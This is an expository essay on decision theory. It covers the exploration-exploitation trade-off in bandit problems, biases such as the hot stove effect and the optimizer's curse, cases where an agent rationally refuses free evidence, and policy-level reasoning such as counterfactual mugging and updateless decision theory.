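A gambler who can keep reconsidering needs fewer rounds, because after a win she can still leave the machine if it starts losing. Working backwards from the last round shows that a win is worth 0.277 to her with four rounds left and 0.364 with five. A third of those amounts is 0.092 and 0.121, so she should try again if at least five rounds follow. Taking an option that doesn't look best in order to learn its value is called *exploration*, and here it follows from maximising expected utility over several rounds.

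### The Gittins index

Working backwards soon becomes impractical with several unknown machines. If each of n machines can be in any of m conditions, there are mⁿ combinations to consider. John Gittins and David Jones found that an agent can instead solve a separate problem for each machine (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014, *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*).

Their method assumes that play never ends, but that a payoff counts for less the later it comes. Each round's delay multiplies its value by a *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1. A machine's *Gittins index* is the sure payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and playing the machine first, with the right to switch to the payment at any time. In symbols, with rₜ for the payoff in round t and τ for the round in which the agent stops,

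G = max over stopping rules of E[Σ δᵗ rₜ] / E[Σ δᵗ]

where both sums run over the rounds before τ. The optimal rule is always to play the machine with the highest index. It depends on the idle machines staying as they were, and on a play of one machine revealing nothing about another.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, illustrate the idea with boxes instead of machines. An agent may keep one prize, and already has an open box worth 10. For a fee of 1 each, it can open box A, which holds 14 with probability 1/2, or box B, which holds 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one more box, A would be better, with an expected value of 11 after the fee, against 10.6 for B. But opening B first, and then A if B is empty, is worth 11.4, while the reverse order is worth 11.3. The indices give the right order without this comparison. A box's index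 is the sure prize that would make it just not worth opening. The index is 12 for A, since 1/2 × (14 − 12) equals the fee, and 13 for B, so the agent should open B first.

*Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces index values from Gittins's 1979 paper for a discount factor of 0.75. The unknown machine has an index of 0.6211 before any play and 0.4256 after one loss. Both are higher than the expected payoffs, 0.5 and 0.333, because they include the value of learning. If the steady machine paid 0.6, a greedy gambler would never try the unknown one, but a gambler using the index would.

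At 0.45, however, she should quit after a single loss under the index rule, just as she would under the greedy rule. A more patient gambler with a discount factor of 0.9 would continue, because all the rounds after the next one count for as much as nine immediate rounds, and she needs only seven. But she too should quit if she loses her first two plays, which happens to 4% of gamblers on a machine that pays 80% of the time.

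No discount factor below 1 removes the risk. With discounting, the whole future is worth only a limited number of present rounds, and each loss makes another try less promising. After enough losses, another try is expected to lose more than it gains, and even a good machine can produce that many losses in a row.

### Sellers who settle on the wrong price

The economist Michael Rothschild applied this reasoning to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), each price is an arm. The seller has a prior over demand, chooses from finitely many prices, and maximises discounted profit over an infinite future. Rothschild proved that even under the optimal policy, the seller may fail to identify the best price, which he called *incomplete learning*.

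Andrew McLennan showed in 1984, in a case with two possible demand curves, that even a seller who can charge any price in a range may stop learning. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example with a greedy seller. The chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. A seller who is two-thirds confident in the second curve maximises expected revenue by charging exactly 1. At that price the chance of a sale is 0.5 on both curves, so customers' decisions never change the seller's confidence or the price. Yet 1 is the wrong price on either curve, since the best price is about 0.78 on the first and 1.33 on the second.

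Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a more general version of the discounted problem. They proved that the agent's beliefs converge under broad conditions, but not always to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some cases and not in others.

These results depend on discounting. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted form of the Gittins rule learns completely. In these results, "optimal" also means best on average over the prior. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) notes that this may not reassure a seller, who faces only one actual market and may care most about revenue there.

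### When greed fails, and when it is enough

Bandit researchers long believed that greedy agents do badly in general, but their proofs covered only special cases. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave general proofs. One of them needs only the fact that an agent can't expect its estimate of a fixed quantity to fall. Suppose both machines are unknown, with expected payoffs of 0.50 and 0.45, so that the expected difference is 0.05. If the gambler ever tries the worse-looking machine, the expected difference must have fallen to zero or below by then. But its average across the possible outcomes, measured when she switches or at the end if she never does, is still 0.05. Since the difference can't be more than 1, there is at least a 5% chance that it stays positive and she never tries the other machine.

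This holds even if she can learn something about one machine by playing the other. If her prior also assigns enough probability to the untried machine being excellent, her expected losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a greedy agent succeeds. It depends on whether the problem has a *decoy*, an alternative account of the payoffs that the agent can't rule out by playing the option that would be best if that account were true. For a gambler facing a machine with a chance of 0.8, the hypothesis that the chance is 0.2 is a decoy. If it were true, the steady machine would be the better choice, but the steady machine pays 0.45 on either hypothesis, so playing it can't show which is right. If there is no decoy, a greedy agent eventually finds the best option. This happens, for example, when the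 chances of two machines are known to add up to a certain total, because playing either one then gives evidence about both. The researchers found that decoys exist in most standard bandit problems.

In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026), a series of agents share one record of results, and each controls a few consecutive rounds, so an agent may explore early in its turn to do better later. Even so, for any fixed length of turn, there is a positive probability that the agents as a group give up on the better option.

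Forcing an occasional random try would prevent this, though each try can reduce the payoff. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Keskin and Zeevi (2017) found another remedy for agents who repeatedly estimate an unknown quantity and then act as if the estimate were exact. These agents can learn the true value if they limit how much past data they use, because old data then no longer keep the estimate from changing.

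Whether to aim for certainty at all depends on how long the agent will play. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, argue that over a fixed number of rounds, a small risk of settling on a worse option can reduce the total reward less than continued exploration would. Their agent stays greedy but adds imaginary results to its record. If the gambler credited the unknown machine with four wins in five imaginary plays, she would leave it at the start only after four straight losses, which would happen with probability 0.0016 if its true chance of winning were 0.8. She would also take longer to leave a bad machine. In simulations, well-calibrated versions of this rule matched or beat leading methods. However, the gambler makes these better choices by using scores that no longer reflect what she believes about her chances of winning.

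### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the *hot stove effect* after this remark. They modelled learners who repeat what has worked, and found that such learners become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. People and organisations may therefore avoid risk or change without particularly disliking either. The bias is weaker in slow or imprecise learners, who give an option more chances, but they also stay longer with bad options.

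The effect arises because a learner who overrates an option keeps taking it and finds out, while one who underrates it stops. The slot machines make the size of the bias easy to calculate. Suppose the unknown machine's true chance is 0.5, exactly what the gambler expected at the start, and that many greedy gamblers each play three rounds:

| Results on the unknown machine | Share of gamblers | Final estimate |
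| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss, then quits | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| Win, loss, loss | 1/8 | 0.40 |
| Two wins and a loss, starting with a win | 1/4 | 0.60 |
| Three wins | 1/8 | 0.80 |

Five in eight gamblers underestimate the machine, and the average estimate is 0.47. If they all had to play it three times, half would underestimate it and the average would be 0.5.

This is consistent with the rule that an agent can't expect its estimate to fall. The table's averages assume a true chance of 0.5, which the gambler doesn't know. When she averages over every chance possible under her prior, her expected final estimate is still 0.5, so she has no reason to adjust it upwards.

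In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that the bias remains even when a poor estimate only makes the learner sample the option less, rather than abandon it entirely. *The Hot Stove Effect* extends the argument to Bayesian learners, most of whom underestimate the option's value.

### The optimizer's curse

A different bias makes the *chosen* option look too good, and it can occur in a single choice with no learning afterwards. Suppose an agent estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No estimate is biased by itself, but the agent picks the highest, which averages about 0.85. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

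The curse weakens when the options really differ, because the highest estimate then owes more to real value and less to luck. It weakens more slowly than the original paper reported, owing to an error in its simulation. These are figures from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction:

| Separation between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
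| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the option's value, not as the value itself. Suppose the true values of such options have a mean of m and a standard deviation of v, and that the errors have a standard deviation of e. If both are normally distributed, an option with an estimate of x has a posterior mean of

m + k(x − m), where k = v² / (v² + e²)

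The correction moves each estimate towards m, and moves it further when the errors are large. If all the options are known to be worth the same, v and k are both zero, and the agent expects m whichever it picks. If m is 0 and v and e are both 1, the highest of three raw estimates averages 1.20, but the option with that estimate is worth 0.60 on average. The correction halves the estimate, which gives the right average.

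Picking the option with the highest posterior mean doesn't bring the bias back. Each posterior mean is already that option's average true value given all the estimates. The agent's choice depends only on those estimates, so knowing which option it chose adds no information.

The correction can also change which option is better. With m at 0 and v at 1, an estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.6. An estimate of 2 with an error of standard deviation 1 shrinks only to 1, so the option with the lower estimate is the better choice.

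All this requires the agent to know how large its errors are, how much the true values vary, and whether its errors tend to occur together. If it believes that e is 0.5 when it is really 1, it will expect 0.96 from the option that looks best of the three but get 0.60 on average. Smith and Winkler's approach can use hierarchical Bayesian analysis to estimate the mean and spread of the true values from the options' own estimates. But if each option has only one estimate, the agent can learn only the sum v² + e² from the scatter of the estimates. It needs something more, such as repeated estimates of the same option, to separate real differences from errors.

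Correcting for the optimizer's curse does not remove the hot stove effect. The greedy gambler already uses posterior means, so on average the machine she chooses pays what she expects, but she can still play the worse machine for the rest of her life.

### Learning from one's own interventions with a wrong causal model

The gambler considered the truth possible, since her prior included a chance of 0.8. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study agents who may have ruled the truth out. Such an agent has beliefs about what causes what, intervenes by setting some variable, and updates on the result. It is in a *steady state* if its act is best by its own beliefs and the result gives it no reason to change them.

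One of their examples is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn each day, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe expects a utility of 9 if it performs the ritual and 0 if it skips it. Every sunrise confirms the tribe's forecast, but the true model predicts the same sunrises, so they can't reveal the mistake. Skipping a single ritual would reveal it. Caring more about the future helped the gambler, but it wouldn't help the tribe, which is certain of its model and so expects to learn nothing from the experiment.

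Other mistakes produce evidence that corrects them. The paper also models the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but the bounty yields −5. He had given this result a probability of zero, so he can't conditionalise on it without dividing by zero. The researchers therefore give their agents fallback beliefs for results they had thought impossible. The governor then adopts a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

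If chance affects the results, an agent may never settle on one option. Suppose two levers each pay off half the time, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the left lever pays 75% of the time and the right one 50%, or the reverse. When it pulls the left lever, it gets a payoff about half the time, which supports the hypothesis that the right lever is better. After enough pulls it switches, and the same thing happens on the right. The agent switches back and forth forever, and no amount of data leads it to the truth, because neither hypothesis is true.

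Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its list of hypotheses is incomplete. It can't say what is missing, but it gives each act a probability of producing a result it can't explain, and puts a value on that discovery. This gives it a reason to experiment that the tribe lacked. The reason is strongest when the familiar options are poor, so an agent that is doing well under a false model may still not test that model.

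## An unmarked clock: when an agent expects its own learning to mislead it

The gambler had to pay for her evidence, because she could learn about a machine only by playing it. An agent can also have reason to refuse free evidence. Suppose the bettor from the racecourse is about to glance at an unmarked clock with one hand. The hand points in one of 60 evenly spaced directions, numbered 0 to 59, and she considers each equally likely. She can locate the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, she can tell from a glance only that it points to 52, 53 or 54.

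She may buy either of two bets, which cost 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand points to an odd number, and the other pays $1 if it points to an even number. Before she glances, each bet has a 50% chance of winning and an expected value of 50 − 60 = −10 cents, so she should buy neither.

Suppose she glances while the hand points to 53. Two of the three remaining positions are even, so her probability for an even number rises to 2/3, and the bet on even looks worth about 7 cents. She buys it and loses her 60 cents, because 53 is odd. She would lose wherever the hand pointed, since every odd number has two even neighbours and every even number has two odd ones. Ahmed and Salow, who adapted the clock from an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, point out that she can work this out in advance. She should expect to lose 60 cents if she glances and nothing if she doesn't, so she should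 refuse to look.

### Evidence that overlaps

The clock violates Good's assumption that the possible observations form a partition, with exactly one of them true. If the hand points to 52, she learns that it is at "51, 52 or 53", and if it points to 53, she learns that it is at "52, 53 or 54". Both statements are true when the hand points to 52, though she learns only the first. She also can't tell that the first is all she has learned. If she could, she would deduce that the hand points to 52, because only that position produces exactly that evidence, and she would win every time.

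Good values an observation by how much the best act will seem to be worth after each possible result. After any glance, the best bet seems to be worth about 7 cents, so his method gives the glance that value, but the glance actually costs her 60 cents. She loses because her probability for an odd number always moves away from the truth, to 1/3 when the number is odd and 2/3 when it is even, though it still averages to 0.5.

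One might object that people can always tell what their evidence is, so the case must misdescribe what a glance provides. Ahmed and Salow reply that this thought is natural, but so is their description of the glance, and the two conflict. Some philosophers have worked out a formal treatment of the clock in which Good's theorem holds, and others have criticised it. Ahmed and Salow leave that dispute open and argue only that "look before you leap" was supposed to be obvious, and it isn't if it depends on a disputed theory of perception.

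A second objection is that evidence can't guide someone who doesn't know what her evidence is. They reply with an ancient example, Chrysippus's dog, which finds no scent on two of three paths and sets off down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief without knowing that it has that belief. This seems right about dogs, but the bettor might notice which bet she is about to buy. If she understands the clock and sees that she is about to bet on even, she has proof that the number is odd.

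A variant of the case avoids this problem. Suppose the clock stays visible slightly longer when the number is odd, which lets her see the exact position, but she can't tell that she had the extra time. She will then be certain that the number is odd when it is odd, and 2/3 confident that it is odd when it is even, so she will buy the bet on odd every time. She learns nothing from noticing this choice, because she knew in advance that she would make it. The bet wins half the time, so looking costs her 10 cents on average. She also expects her probability for an odd number to rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.83, which couldn't happen if her evidence formed a partition.

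The last objection is that a glance should make her most confident in the middle position. If she gave the true position a probability of 0.8 and each neighbour 0.1, she would buy the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow agree, but they show that the problem returns at some price whenever she gives each neighbour more than 0.25. If each neighbour gets 0.3, it returns at any price between 50 and 60 cents. She might have good evidence for spreading her confidence evenly, such as a long record of guesses that were right one time in three and never wrong by more than one position.

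### Doubting one's own updating

Even an agent whose evidence forms a partition has to process that evidence correctly. Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalise, not just to do it. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that this certainty is unreasonable. Whether someone will conditionalise is an empirical question. A stroke or a drug could prevent it, and psychologists have documented many ways in which people fail to do it. Neth notes that any physical agent, including an AI, can malfunction. An agent that gave failure a probability of zero could never revise that by conditionalising, however much evidence it found of its own unreliability.

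Recall the tipster, whose forecast was worth hearing because it raised the bettor's expected utility from 0.20 to 0.36. Suppose she thinks there is a probability e that she will act on the reverse of whatever he says. Skyrms describes an extreme version of this, in which a captor puts a worm into a prisoner's brain that makes the prisoner conditionalise on the opposite of the evidence. If the bettor reverses a forecast of a loss, she takes a bet worth −0.40. If she reverses a forecast of a win, she declines to bet and gets 0. Since she hears a forecast of a loss with probability 0.4, acting on the reverse is worth 0.4 × (−0.40) = −0.16 on average. Listening is therefore worth

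(1 − e) × 0.36 + e × (−0.16) = 0.36 − 0.52e

This falls below 0.20 once e is more than about 0.31. Beyond that point, she should cover her ears and place her bet.

When the evidence is less useful, a much smaller doubt about one's own updating is enough to justify refusing it. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, winning $1 if right and losing $2 if wrong, or decline. Before choosing, she may see the first toss. If she conditionalises, she will ignore it and decline. But she gives probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy, which would make her 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then take a bet with an expected value of −$0.50. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, so she should refuse to see it if she has any doubt that she will conditionalise.

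In another example, the coin has an unknown bias, so the first toss is informative about the second. If it lands heads, Ann should give heads on the second toss a probability of 2/3, which makes an even-money $1 bet on heads worth 33 cents. But she might overreact and instead take a bet on heads that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth −$2 by her present standards. (Neth puts her overconfident probability at 0.9, where the two bets tie, so it needs to be slightly higher for her to prefer the riskier one.) If she overreacts with probability ε, seeing the toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars, so she should refuse to see it if ε is more than 1/7.

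Neth proves that an agent with any doubt about whether she will conditionalise should refuse evidence before some decision. Suppose some evidence should leave Ann's probability for a claim at 0.3 but might leave it at 0.7. If it leaves it at 0.7, she will favour an even-money bet on the claim, though she now thinks the bet would be bad given that evidence. Whatever the two probabilities are, some odds lie between them, so there is always a decision before which she should refuse the evidence. The proof assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to which act is actually best. Under that assumption, doubts about updating can never make information more valuable.

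This result shows only that a troublesome decision exists, not that an agent will often face one. If the bettor's e is 0.1, listening to the tipster is still worth 0.31, well above 0.20. But Neth's examples weaken a popular argument for expected utility theory. Its supporters often reject rival theories because, under those theories, agents should sometimes avoid free evidence. The same is true under expected utility theory for agents who doubt themselves. Neth thinks such doubts may also explain why some people decline medical tests or avoid checking their investments every day.

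### When looking is itself evidence

Some agents should refuse to look at evidence even though they are certain to learn the truth and to conditionalise on it. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent may see inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. An evidential agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, for the extra $1,000, so looking is strong evidence that the box is empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it takes one box without looking. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a version in which the experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent pays, and on these figures it would pay up to $979,000.

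Schwarz uses the case to show what is wrong with Good's calculation. Suppose the agent is confident that it will refuse to look and take one box, so it assigns probability 0.99 to the box being full. Good's method uses this present probability to weight what the agent would get after each observation. The expected value of looking is then 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than that of not looking. But if the agent did look, it should no longer expect a full box.

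A causal agent doesn't mind looking into the Newcomb box, since it will take both boxes anyway. Schwarz's "Rain" case is the one that troubles it. The agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes:

| | Black box | White box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The predictor forecast that the agent would look | $1 | $0 |
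| The predictor forecast that the agent would not look | $0 | $2 |

The agent thinks the two forecasts equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 by its present probabilities. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw that it would look, and so it will take the black box. But looking can't change a forecast the predictor has already made, so a causal agent deciding whether to look still gives each forecast probability 0.5. By those probabilities, the black box is worth only 50 cents. The agent therefore prefers not to look, because looking would change its later choice, and the weather is irrelevant to this preference.

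Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, had already studied acts that are evidence for a state without tending to cause it. He showed that when such an act may influence later choices, causal decision theory can recommend against using itself for those choices. If the agent knows that it will use the theory anyway, the theory may advise against a free observation, and may even favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But if the agent can control its later choices, the theory never advises against a free observation. In the Rain case, an agent that could bind itself to take the white box would assign looking a value of $1, the same as not looking, so it would have no reason to avoid the window.

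### Is the evidential agent an ostrich?

David Lewis said that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it, even when the agent pays not to see into the box. In that version, the agent pays to stop its later self from making a choice it now considers bad. They offer a new case in which the agent doesn't have this reason to avoid information.

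John is a prisoner whose captors have told him that they tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he sees red now.

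If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may have caused this red light himself in the first round, so it is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that the chance is then about 86.7%, in a version where the light's brightness differs between rounds so John never has the same experience twice. Without this detail, he would keep his dollar under a minority view about how to reason when unsure what time it is. The evidential theorist must tell John to pay, although paying can't affect the coin and John has no later decision to protect.

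One-boxers argue that their opponents end up poorer, but here that argument counts against evidentialists. The captors torture half of the prisoners who pay and half of those who don't, and the payers end up poorer. Payers do better only if one counts red lights instead of prisoners. Torture follows about 87% of the red lights that payers see and 90% of those that non-payers see, and the payers' figure is lower because they give themselves extra red lights. This seems a more serious problem for evidential decision theory than Newcomb's problem, because its supporters can't point to greater winnings here.

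Critics of evidential decision theory had already proposed other cases. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Frank Arntzenius described one in which a predictor forecasts whether an agent will win or lose its bets, and an evidential agent tends to lose money in the long run. Ian Wells described a case in which an evidential agent is certain to end up poorer than a causal one. Arif Ahmed replied that Wells's two agents have different beliefs about what they will do, and so don't face the same decision. Ahmed also thinks that a theory deserves comparison with the ostrich only if it tells agents to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that evidential decision theory doesn't do this, but they still think its advice to John is foolish.

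### Can causal decision theory keep Good's theorem?

Skyrms accepted that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory but argued that it holds for causal decision theory. His version, like Lewis's, uses states that the agent's acts can't affect. A state and an act together fix the chance of each consequence. His proof requires that, given the act and the state, learning the result of an observation changes neither how good a consequence is nor its chance. The agent then learns from the result only which state it is in, and Good's argument works as before.

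The Rain case seems to meet both conditions. The states are the predictor's two forecasts, and the weather changes neither the value of money nor what is in the boxes. But in Skyrms's calculation, the agent learns only the result of the observation. An agent that learned only about the weather would still think the two forecasts equally likely, and would take the white box. The agent in the Rain case also learns that it looked, and that changes its choice.

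Schwarz calls Skyrms's argument "hand-wavy" and tries to work out what a full proof would need. He evaluates looking and not looking as two acts, each on the supposition that the agent performs it. One requirement is that the agent's choices make no difference to how likely each observation is. The Rain case violates this requirement if the fact that the agent looked is part of what it observes. Another requirement is that an act is as likely to bring a given amount of utility whether or not the agent knows the result. A crime novel violates this requirement because the plot summary would spoil it. Schwarz thinks the problem is wider, because anyone who learns a fact also learns that they know it, so what people can learn in realistic cases never forms a partition.

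Even these requirements are not enough. In a case that Schwarz calls "Middle Knowledge", a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no reason to favour either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw this offers the agent a note naming the box, and the agent is 90% sure that the note is right. If the agent ignores the note, it will take the box with the dollar. If it reads the note, it will follow it and expect 90 cents, so a causal agent prefers not to read it. But before choosing, the agent doesn't know which box it will take, so each box looks worth 50 cents. Good's method values choosing now at the score of the best-looking act, which is 50 cents, even though the agent can expect $1.

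Skyrms's proof therefore covers less than he claimed, because it doesn't apply to an agent whose own choices are evidence about the payoffs. It does apply to the example of the bettor and the tipster, since neither the bettor's decision to listen nor her choice of bet is evidence about the race.

### Making an act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle, *Conditionality*, in place of Good's theorem. According to this principle, a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. Suppose someone must bet on heads or tails, and can make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. They then have four plans: heads either way, tails either way, heads only if it rains, and tails only if it rains. The first two are the original options, so the best of the four must be at least as good as the better of those two.

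An agent can follow such a plan without ever learning the answer. If the bettor had a machine that read the clock exactly, she could tell it to buy the bet on odd when the number is odd and the bet on even when it is even, and she would gain 40 cents every time. Glancing also makes her bet depend on where the hand points, but it leads her to buy the wrong bet every time. The principle also helps with Neth's doubts. If the bettor doesn't trust herself with the tipster's forecast, she can instruct a bookmaker to place her bet only if the tipster forecasts a win. These instructions are worth 0.36 to her, however likely she is to misread the forecast herself.

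Conditionality also holds for some agents who don't maximise expected utility. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays $5 million on ten tickets, $1 million on 89 and nothing on one. The same people often prefer $5 million on ten tickets to $1 million on eleven. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences, known as the Allais paradox, but some decision theorists consider it rational. The two choices differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay, so they become the same choice for someone who learns that the winning ticket is not one of those 89. That person would then be willing, in at least one of the two choices, to take an option they now reject. They might therefore refuse the information, but they would have no reason to refuse a machine that carried out their plans.

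Deriving Good's theorem from Conditionality requires two more premises. The first is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question the agent could have stated beforehand, which fails in the clock case. The second is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same result as choosing the best plan in advance. This fails for an agent with Allais preferences and for an agent that might misuse what it learns.

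Conditionality is also limited, because its proof covers only the available plans and relies on the assumption that asking for more plans changes nothing else. For example, a predictor could put less money in the boxes after forecasting that the agent would use the machine. Using the machine would then be bad news, as looking was before.

### What the agent must believe about its later self

Much of what goes wrong in these cases happens because they violate Skyrms's condition that an agent must trust its future beliefs. In the clock case, given that the bettor will later be 2/3 confident that the number is odd, she should now be certain that it is even. If she trusted her future beliefs, she would instead be 2/3 confident that it is odd.

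The bettor who might reverse the tipster's forecast breaks the condition less severely. Suppose that e is 0.4, and that a reversal gives her the probability she should have had after the opposite forecast. Her present probability of a win is about 0.65 given that her later probability will be 0.8, and 0.55 given that it will be 0.3. By her present standards, she should bet in both cases, but she will later decline in the second, so she does better not to listen.

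Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to persuade him that the rocks are safe. Ulysses now thinks the rocks are dangerous even if he supposes that he will later think otherwise, so he arranges not to hear the song and not to be able to act on it if he does. Skyrms also points out that if an agent's present probabilities break the trust condition, someone who knows no more than the agent can offer it bets today and tomorrow that together guarantee it a loss.

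For a single decision, the agent doesn't need to trust its later self fully. Neth proposes that it work out which act its later self would choose in each case, value those acts by its present probabilities, and compare the average with the value of its best act now. Learning is worthwhile if the average is higher, even if the later self will sometimes make mistakes.

Trust also doesn't guarantee that free information is harmless. The evidential agent in Newcomb's problem completely trusts what it would believe after seeing into the box, and the causal agent in the Rain case trusts its later opinion about the forecast, yet both refuse to look. The guarantee requires an agent to believe that it will trust its later opinions and choose accordingly, and that neither its looking nor its later choice affects the states or is evidence about them.

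## A hidden card: whether to compare options before or after the observation

An agent that expects an observation to mislead it can sometimes refuse to look, and if it has already looked, it can still ask whether to act on what it saw. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises this question with a card game.

Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants p to be small. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating the probability he believes. They play only once. Bob is in another room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

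Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it and Bob has no other evidence, he states 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. Showing the card looks better. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob knows this about her, and her silence would have given away a high card and cost her a dollar. These are her losses under each policy, in dollars:

| Policy | Low card | High card | Average |
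| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always hide | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Show only a low card | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Show only a high card | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always show | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Before the draw, Alice would like to commit, with Bob watching, to hiding whichever card she gets, but after drawing a low card, she would like to be free to show it.

Randomising doesn't help Alice. Bob can't expect his probability to rise or fall, so p averages 1/2 under every policy, and the average of p² is 1/4 plus the variance of p. Anything Bob learns about her card increases that variance and so raises her average loss. If she showed half of her low cards at random, for example, she would lose 33 cents on average.

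### Comparing acts and comparing policies

After drawing the card, Alice can compare acts, choosing the a with the highest E[U | a, o]. Or she can compare policies as she would have done before the draw. The expected utility of a policy π is

E[U | π] = Σₒ P(o | π) · E[U | π, o]

She finds the policy with the highest value and does whatever it prescribes for the card she has, written π(o).

The two methods agree if the problem meets two conditions. One is *independence*: the policy makes no difference to how likely each observation is, so P(o | π) = P(o). The other is *separability*: the payoff after an observation depends only on the act taken after that observation, so E[U | π, o] = E[U | π(o), o]. The value of a policy is then

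E[U | π] = Σₒ P(o) · E[U | π(o), o]

Each term now contains only one of the policy's prescriptions, so the agent can choose each prescription separately. The sum is largest when each prescription is the act that looks best given its observation. Conversely, if a policy prescribes a worse act after some observation with positive probability, replacing that act raises one term and leaves the others unchanged, so the policy wasn't the best. The bettor and the tipster meet both conditions, so "bet only after a forecast of a win" is right both as a plan before the forecast and as a choice after it.

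The card game satisfies independence, because Alice's policy doesn't affect the draw. But it violates separability, because her loss with a high card depends on what she would have done with a low one. The sum therefore doesn't split into a separate choice for each card. If she switches from hiding low cards to showing them, she saves 25 cents when the card is low and loses an extra 75 cents when it is high. High and low cards are equally likely, so the switch costs her 25 cents on average. If she compares acts only after seeing a low card, she counts the saving but not the extra loss.

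### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a starker conflict. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails.

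Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. The conflict doesn't need a perfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability r, the policy of paying is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars and the policy of refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is the better policy once r is above 0.505.

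Causal and evidential agents choose differently in Newcomb's problem, but they make the same choice here. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both refuse to pay when Omega asks, though both would have agreed beforehand. Evidential reasoning doesn't help, because an agent that already knows the coin landed tails can't treat its payment as evidence that it will get $10,000.

Nesov notes that an agent warned in advance could sign a contract that fined it $1,000 for refusing. If it gets no warning, only its way of making decisions can take the contract's place.

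### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed a way of making decisions that would do this. Dai treats the agent as a program and its observations as the program's input. The agent considers what would follow from each output the program could give for that input, everywhere the output matters, including in Omega's prediction. It doesn't conditionalise on the input, so the worlds in which the coin landed heads keep their probability of 1/2, and the agent pays.

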